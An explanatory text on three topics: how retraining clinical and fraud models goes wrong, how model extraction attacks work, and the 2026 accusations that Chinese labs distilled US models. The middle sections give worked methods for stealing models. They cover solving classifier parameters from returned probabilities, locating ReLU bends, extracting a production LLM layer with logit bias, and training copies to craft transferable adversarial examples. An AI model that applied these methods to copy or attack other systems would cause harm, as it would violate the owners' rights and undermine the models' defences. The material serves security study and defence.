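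### Labels that the model has changed

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent 40 cases, so the records show deterioration in only 20 of the 100. The model's precision then appears to be 20% instead of 60%, and its recall 50% instead of 75%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which measured precision was about 65% too low once a model had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

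Retraining on these records would lower the risk that the model predicts for patients with the warning signs. Doctors would then treat fewer of these patients, more would deteriorate, and the next retraining would raise the predicted risk again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proves that predictions for the same inputs can swing widely in this way. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the same concern about replacing a Scottish risk score that family doctors already see.

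The feedback can also hide harm. If a model predicts that some patients will not benefit from treatment and doctors withhold it, the patients' deaths seem to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while still ranking them well by risk, and that a worse ranking after release can even be a sign of benefit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism about the long run, proving that repeated retraining settles on patterns that do not depend on the model for some simplified kinds of feedback.

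Ansari and colleagues correct the measurement by estimating how much the model itself has changed the outcome:

true precision = recorded precision − (change in outcome rate caused by the model) / (share of patients flagged)

Suppose doctors treated 5% of patients before the model arrived and 15% afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's chance of deteriorating by 40 percentage points. The model has therefore lowered the overall deterioration rate by 4 points, and its precision is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 60%. The method recovered the true values in simulation, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients avoids that requirement, but raises ethical objections once doctors rely on the model.

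A bank can experiment more freely. If it flags 500 payments, it could let one in 50 through at random. About 6 of those 10 would be fraud, which would cost €3,000 if each is worth €500. Each of the 10 then counts as 50 payments in the training data. Where people judge the outcome, they should not see the model's prediction. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes a delirium model that was updated with this precaution.

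### What a better average can hide

A model retrained on recent data can lose skills that those data do not require, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues found that tuning their model on more data from community hospitals steadily lowered its performance in academic hospitals.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed models of surgical complications through 1.7 million operations. Alarm-triggered recalibration improved the pneumonia model for both Black and white patients but did not close the accuracy gap that had opened between them over the decade. An operator should therefore test each new version on the groups and rare cases that matter, as well as the whole population.

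Recalibration can also disrupt anything that relies on the old scores. In the same study, the updated readmission model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. The threshold had stayed at 8.8% while readmissions became rarer, so correctly lowered scores probably left fewer patients above it. The operator therefore needs to review every threshold when recalibrating the scores.

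Retraining changes individual answers too. If a new fraud model makes 300 errors in 10,000 payments where the old one made 400, it may have fixed 300 old errors and added 200 new ones. A shop that wrote its own rules around the old model's mistakes could end up worse off. Ong and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions and running regression tests, which check that a new version still handles the cases the old one got right.

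### Testing in the shadows, and going back

In shadow testing, the new version receives live inputs and the operator records its answers, but nobody acts on them. *DEPLOYR* describes a shadow test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their ROC-AUCs were generally several points lower than on historical data, partly because some inputs in the historical records were not available in real time. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using shadow testing to measure how many alerts staff will receive and how well the model works for each subgroup. A shadow test cannot show how people will respond to the new answers, and the old model's decisions still affect the labels.

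A staged rollout sends a small random share of cases to the new version and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. A small stage can reveal only large failures. If the bank handles 10,000 payments a day, including 400 frauds, a 1% stage receives about 28 frauds a week. If the new model catches 75% of them, the margin of error on its recall for that week is about 16 percentage points either way.

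If the new version fails, the operator can roll back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This requires the old model, its thresholds and its pipeline. Rolling back fixes a bad release but not drift, because the old model receives the same changed data. A model that does not use the changed input is an exception. Yang and colleagues' sepsis network without diagnosis codes degraded much less after the codes changed than the one that used them, so a hospital with both could have switched.

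Withdrawing a model makes sense when it does worse than whatever would replace it, as the University of Michigan judged when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020. A drifted model can still be worth keeping while the operator prepares a repair. Even after its decline, the bank's classifier stops 200 frauds with 400 flags. If each fraud costs €500 and each check costs €10, it saves €100,000 for €4,000 of investigators' time.

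## How a model is copied through its answers

The rival that buys the bank's fraud scores can copy the classifier by treating each answer as an equation and solving for the parameters, or by using the answers as labels to train its own model. Which method works depends on what the copy is for, how large the classifier is and how much information the query interface returns.

### What the copy is for

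Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three kinds of copy an attacker might aim for. A functionally equivalent copy matches the original's output on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original on a chosen range of inputs, such as ordinary payments. A copy with high task accuracy gets the right answers, whether or not the original does.

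Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the original makes mistakes. If the bank's classifier misses 100 of 400 frauds, a perfectly faithful copy misses the same 100, while an accurate copy should catch as many of them as it can. A competitor who wants to sell fraud scores would prefer the accurate copy, but a fraudster who wants to know which payments will get past the bank needs the faithful one.

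Interfaces also differ in what they return. The least informative return only a label, such as "fraud". Others add the probability of that label, of several labels or of all labels, and the most informative would return every logit. A language model's interface returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely words.

| Aim | Success means | What the attacker needs to see |
|---|---|---|
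| Functional equivalence | The same output on every input | Probabilities for simple models and precise logits for most neural networks, though labels alone have sufficed for a few small ones |
| High fidelity | The same answers on typical inputs, mistakes included | Labels, but probabilities work better |
| Task accuracy | Right answers on real cases | Labels or probabilities, or text from a language model |

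### Solving for the parameters

The simplest case is logistic regression, a common type of classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who sees p can undo the exponential by taking the log-odds:

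ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This is a linear equation in the unknown parameters, and each query supplies another. Suppose the bank's classifier has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and the rival sends it three payments to classify.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
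| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the rival now has the whole model. If the bank later recalibrates only the intercept, the rival can update the copy with one more query.

A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries recover it, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the bank's training set. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price then, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 113 queries would have cost about six cents. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service, and copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

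The same idea extends to a small neural network, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker must solve them approximately, using the kind of gradual adjustment that trains a model. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries were enough to make a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases.

A decision tree needs a different attack because its output does not change smoothly. The tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and each leaf tends to have its own confidence value, which the attacker can use to identify it. By changing one feature of an input at a time and noting when the value changes, the attacker finds the thresholds at which the tree branches. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,150 queries to copy a tree that judged German credit applications.

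Hiding the probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Suppose the bank returns only "fraud" when p is above 0.5 and "genuine" otherwise. The rival holds x₂ at 0 and varies x₁, halving the search interval each time, and finds that the verdict flips at x₁ = −0.25. With x₁ at 0, the verdict flips at x₂ = 0.5. The bank's decision boundary is the line through these two points, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. Finding each point to within a thousandth of the starting interval takes about ten queries, so the rival needs about twenty queries instead of three. It also can't recover the probabilities from the verdicts, because weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 would give the same verdicts but different probabilities. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations did.

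### Finding the bends in a small neural network

Many neural networks use units called ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function the network computes is therefore made of flat pieces. If an attacker moves an input steadily in one direction, the output follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off, where the line bends.

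A network with a single unit shows what a bend reveals. Let its output be

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

The unit switches at the point (−0.25, 0). As x₁ increases through that point, the slope of the output jumps from 0 to 6. As x₂ increases through it, the slope jumps from −3 to 0. Each jump is the size of the weight into the unit multiplied by the weight out of it, so the first input weight is twice the size of the second. To compare their signs, the attacker increases both inputs at the same rate. The slope then jumps by 3. It would jump by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite.

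The attacker can't learn the absolute size of the weights. Doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weight coming out leaves every answer unchanged, so many sets of parameters describe the same function. For networks of this type, an attack through the answers can therefore achieve at most functional equivalence.

Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Other units add the same slope on both sides of a bend, so their contribution cancels when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other. To find which side of the bend is the active one, the attacker changes the inputs in a way that affects only one unit and checks whether the output changes. Once the hidden layer is known, the attacker can find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations. For networks of up to 50,000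 parameters, the copies gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 test images. For networks of 100,000 parameters, they agreed on 99.98% of the images, using about 1.2 million queries.

In a deeper network, the attacker can't control the inputs to the later layers directly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore recover the first layer, calculate its outputs, and repeat the attack on the next layer. They treat the network like a cipher whose key is the parameters. With about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, they extracted a 100,000-parameter network, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They had to know the network's architecture, send any input they liked and see raw outputs at 64-bit precision, and few commercial interfaces allow all of this.

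Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly, because they behave unusually in only a tiny part of the input space, which the attacker can find only by luck. On images with 256 brightness levels, a network of this kind with only 12 units can require billions of queries. Training rarely produces such networks, which is why attacks succeed on ordinary ones.

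### Recovering parameters from labels alone

If the interface returns only labels, an attacker cannot see the bends in the output. But the decision boundary is made of flat pieces, and it changes direction wherever a unit switches on or off. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) follow the boundary until it turns and use the turns to recover the weights. They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a network trained on small colour photographs.

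*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the experiments on trained networks behind that result carried out one step by looking inside the network, which an outsider could not do. That step was deciding which side of each bend is active. Ito and colleagues replaced it with a calculation on data the attack has already collected, and ran the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks from the outside. Their networks had 4 or 6 hidden layers of only 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random numbers rather than the pictures of digits and clothes the networks had learned to classify.

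The methods are improving quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude and extends it to LeNet-5, a small image network. Attackers may also stop needing to know the architecture, since *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does without it. Depth remains an obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch, and the chance of that falls exponentially with depth.

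### One layer of a production language model

These attacks don't work on large language models, which take words as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to an input, and which contain components the attacks can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still recovered one layer by starting from the output end.

A language model turns its input text into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The output layer, a matrix **W**, converts the hidden state into one logit for each of the l words or word fragments in the vocabulary. l is much larger than h. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 entries, while the widths of Meta's first LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

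Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the hidden state only two numbers, and that the logits are

(a, b, a + b, 2a − b)

for a hidden state (a, b). Three prompts that produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 5) return the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (2, 5, 7, −1). The third list is 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. However many prompts the attacker sends, every new list of logits will be a combination of the first two. The number of lists that are not combinations of the others is the rank of the matrix they form, and here it equals the hidden dimension, 2.

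For a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts. Rounding errors keep any list from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker estimates the rank from the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, these values dropped sharply after the 2,047th.

The same calculation gives the output layer **W**, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix **G**. A model with output layer **W** · **G** and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of **G** would produce the same logits, so the attacker can't tell from the answers which output layer is the real one.

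No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest words, and let users add a bias to the logits of words they chose. Adding a large bias B to a word i pushes it into the top five, next to the word R that was likeliest before. Both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

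zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here z is the original logit and y the log-probability the interface returns. With B = 100 and yᵢ − y_R = 93, word i's logit is 7 below that of word R. Each query reveals four logits this way. To find the width h, the attacker needs slightly more than h logits from each of slightly more than h prompts. This takes roughly h²/4 queries, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of queries. Recovering the output layer takes more queries, because the attacker needs logits for the whole vocabulary.

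| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that the dimensions were right. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the output layers of the GPT-3.5 models. After they disclosed the method, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's recommendations include stopping users from combining a bias with log-probabilities in the same query, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

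The output layer can't answer a question by itself, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* is therefore misleading in listing this result among attacks that copy what a model can do, although it adds that recovering all the parameters of billion-parameter models remains impractical. The attack mattered more because it proved that a minor interface feature can leak exact facts about a commercial model.

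### Training a student on the answers

An attacker who wants a useful copy of a large model has to distil it by training a second model, called the student, on its answers. The student can have a different architecture and be a very different size.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends largely on which ones they choose. The best are real, unlabelled cases of the kind the original model handles, which the bank's rival would have if it were already in business. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all the training images from two public datasets, without their labels. The attacker queried the original on only 250 of them and used a training method that also learns from the rest.

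| Dataset | Original's accuracy | Copy, 250 queries and unlabelled images | Copy, 4,000 queries alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95.8% | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Unlabelled data thus helped more than making sixteen times as many queries. Few attackers will have their victim's own training images, however, so these figures are close to an attacker's best case.

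A harder test used an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker queried it on about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection, and trained a student on the answers. The student's top choice was correct for 64.5% of test images, compared with 62.5% when the same student was trained on ImageNet's own labels. The original scored 84.2%, so training on its answers closed less than a tenth of the gap between it and the student trained on labels. The results hardly changed when the interface returned only the five highest probabilities.

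An attacker without suitable data can use whatever pictures are available, an idea Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019 as Knockoff Nets. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker as knowing nothing about the original model's architecture, its training data or even the meaning of its output classes. The attacker sends the model ImageNet photographs, records the full list of probabilities for each, and trains a publicly available network, already trained on other images, to return the same lists. A bird classifier shown a photograph of a sofa still has to spread its probability over bird species, and how it does so carries some information about the shapes and colours it responds to.

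*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while later methods that generate all their own images need millions. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a follow-up study in which the attack worked even if the copy had a different architecture, provided that both networks started from pre-trained ones. This condition is now easy to meet because many developers start from a public model. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

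### Copying a language model's skills

The obvious way to copy a language model is to collect its answers and train a smaller model to give each one a high probability. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that this wastes queries. A prompt can have many good answers, and a smaller model that sees only one may memorise its wording. Commercial models also learn partly from comparisons between better and worse answers, which this method leaves out.

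Their method, LoRD, makes such comparisons without human judges.

1. The student writes two answers of its own to a prompt.
2. Training moves the student towards the original model's answer to that prompt.
3. The attacker checks which of the student's two answers became more probable as a result. That answer probably resembles the original's, so it counts as the better one.
4. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and the cycle repeats.

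If neither of the student's answers is good enough, the original model's answer replaces the better of the two. One answer from the original can guide many rounds of training. Because the student learns mostly from its own text, it may also pick up less of any hidden watermark in the original's answers.

Liang and colleagues copied skills from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo into Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, using 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for each question-answering task.

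| Task | Original | Student before | Ordinary copying | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English (BLEU-4) | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| Finnish to English (BLEU-4) | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 |
| Everyday physical reasoning, PIQA (accuracy) | 82.8% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Common misconceptions, TruthfulQA (accuracy) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% |

Most of the gain came from copying by any method, and LoRD added a little more. On TruthfulQA the differences are within the variation between runs. According to the paper's introduction, the student scores only 0 to 3 points below the original on tasks that need extra knowledge, but the tables show wider gaps, such as 4.3 points on PIQA. Sixteen sentences can't teach a model Finnish. The student had very likely learned much of the language already, and the examples taught it the answer format the test required.

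Safe behaviour can transfer too. On one set of prompts designed to test safety, copying with LoRD cut the student's toxicity score from 7.92 to 3.55. But the attacker had deliberately queried the original model on such prompts, and an attacker who wanted only the model's programming ability would have little reason to do so.

### What the student does not learn

A student does not receive the original's parameters, and its answers often differ from the original's on unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues measured this with a classifier for pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the original's exact training data and settings, so only chance differences in training remained. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of ordinary test images, on 65% to 74% of images altered to mislead the original, and on 59% to 66% of images of random noise.

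Later work sometimes cites the 93% figure as a general maximum, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) mentions it without saying that it comes from one dataset. In the paper by Jagielski and colleagues that reported the figure, a copy of the house-number classifier reached 97.6%. Agreement is easier to reach when the original is nearly always right, because a copy that is also nearly always right will agree with it. The clothing classifier was only about 90% accurate, so more answers depend on chance.

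The training data usually stay hidden as well, but not always. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of classifier, stores some of its training examples as parameters. When Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations for such a model that classified handwritten digits, the solution included recognisable images of individual training digits.

A copy also reflects the original model as it was when queried. If the bank retrains its classifier after fraudsters change tactics, the rival's copy still imitates the old version. It agrees with the new classifier less often, and its accuracy drifts like that of any unmaintained model, until the rival retrains it on new answers.

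### Using the copy against the original

A fraudster with the two-input classifier extracted above can plan an evasion without sending another query. A payment at (0, 0) scores 0.622, and the bank flags anything over 0.5, so the log-odds must fall by 0.5 to avoid a flag. Since the weights are 2 and −1, the fraudster can lower x₁ by 0.25 or raise x₂ by 0.5, whichever is easier.

For image classifiers, the equivalent is an adversarial example, a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make the model give a wrong answer. Computing one efficiently requires the model's parameters, so the attacker computes it on a copy and tries it on the original. Papernot and colleagues built copies for this purpose in 2017. *D-ADD* (2025) describes this type of attack as starting from a few seed images and repeatedly adding small changes to them to make new queries, which focuses the copy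 on the original's decision boundary. These copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks, but they only need a boundary close enough to the original's for the same altered images to cross both.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, transfer when those made on one model also fool another. Jagielski and colleagues computed adversarial examples on networks they had extracted almost exactly, and 100% of them also fooled the originals. The originals had between 50,000 and 400,000 parameters, and the copies agreed with them on at least 99.3% of test images. A student model trained on the original's answers matches it less closely, so its transfer rate is likely to be lower. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* cites work in which copies of language models shared the original's weaknesses to adversarial examples,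 which suggests that some examples made on ordinary copies also transfer.

A copy can also let attackers breach privacy with fewer queries to the original model. Other researchers had reconstructed people's faces from a face-recognition model with about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for the 40 people it could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. These reconstructions looked the same as those from the original, and the owner would have seen only a twentieth as many queries.

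## Copying of commercial language models and the law

American developers of large language models say that Chinese competitors have used many thousands of accounts to copy their models. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its technology, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Google, Anthropic and three US government agencies have since published accusations of their own.

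### What the accusers have reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including sending requests through third-party routers that hid their source. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically. Defense One (2026) quotes a more cautious passage, in which OpenAI calls its evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation. Neither outlet quotes the number of accounts or queries.

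In the same month, according to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, attributed the attacks on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to Chinese firms. Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In its own report, however, Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world.

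Anthropic published the first large figures on such copying in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, resellers that run large pools of accounts. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

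In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic named seven companies.

| Company and its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen on the text |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
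| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers' requests |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected reasoning traces and used Claude to clean them |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude |
| MiniMax | No count | Not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company to harvest exchanges |
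| SenseTime | No count | Not given | Bought transcripts from resellers |

Unauthorised distillation can also harm the copier's own customers, whose data go to a foreign company without their knowledge. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi. One came from a user who was probably linked to the Chinese military and wanted to analyse camera footage of a single person. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

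On 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies write that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also accuses Z.ai of distilling reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

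### Why copiers want reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. A student model trained only on "17 × 24 = 408" learns one fact, but if the example also shows that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the model learns three easy steps that also work for other numbers.

A developer can also teach reasoning without a teacher model, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the attempts that reach the right answer. This is slow at first, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one useful example, while a teacher that is right half the time needs about two.

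In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared the two methods on an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME, an American mathematics contest, after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after training on R1's traces. Nobody objected to this copying because DeepSeek owned R1.

Copying some of a commercial model's abilities can take little data. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on a Google model's reasoning traces for only 1,000 questions. The number of AIME problems the open model solved rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. It had already learned a great deal of mathematics from its original training text, and the traces mainly taught it to work through problems at length. An attacker who starts with a weak model should expect a smaller improvement.

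Frontier models can also be used to grade answers when training another model. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise a good attempt, which is easy in arithmetic but hard for an essay or a piece of legal advice. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, lists such grading among the main methods of copying and calls reasoning traces a prime target. Providers usually show users only a summary of the trace for this reason, and much of the activity that Anthropic describes was an effort to recover the full trace.

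### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders cannot check the attribution because it rests on the accusing companies' own unreleased account records. These companies also have an interest in the result. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and it argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on advanced chips. The newsletter Latent Space noted that the post appeared shortly before DeepSeek's expected V4 release and while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for stricter controls. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published the same day as Anthropic's post, isn't independent confirmation because Anthropic is a member.

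Anthropic's evidence is still fairly good because it is of several kinds. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each query. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of that traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. The relayed requests are even stronger evidence, because a question that a customer addressed to Kimi should not reach Claude unless Moonshot sends it there. A middleman could have swapped the models, but would have had little reason to replace a cheap one with an expensive one.

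Anthropic's exchange counts are less reliable than its identification of the companies. Proxy networks mix one company's queries with other users', so each total depends on how Anthropic sorted the traffic. Anthropic found, for example, that accounts in one of Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Not every exchange is a training example, either. Of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days, most were used to clean text that Zhipu had already collected. DeepSeek's total rose from 150,000 in the February report to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, but the later figure may include requests relayed for customers, and Anthropic may also have become better at detection.

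The government advisory's accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but not the records behind them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the intelligence agencies, which have sources that companies lack, found their own evidence or relied on what the companies told them. One of the advisory's claims is also in some tension with Anthropic's report. The agencies write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving a Fable model, an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

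The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they also say it released R1 in early 2025. The essay *GPT-5* also dates R1 to January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek published later versions under the same names, so the table matches each American model with the first DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used its answers.

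| American model in the advisory | Release | First DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, autumn 2025 |
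| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | Final V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products and probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Four of the twelve models came out after mid-2025, outside the period the agencies give. The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models and got the end date wrong. The campaign may well have happened, but of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one small model existed when the original R1 appeared. The list is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying.

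A smaller fault in the advisory's list for Moonshot is that it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's parameters for anyone to download and adapt, so training on its answers did not require a false account.

### The Chinese reply and the charge of double standards

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American officials soon threatened sanctions. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations of copying had neither evidence nor a legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

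The argument from timing is weak. A copier can start collecting answers on the day a model is released, as MiniMax allegedly did, and add them to a model already in training. The claim about American companies may be true, but the ministry named none. Permission also matters. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

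Associated Press (2026) reported that, after the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the news agency's questions. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar accusations and said that Beijing took intellectual property seriously.

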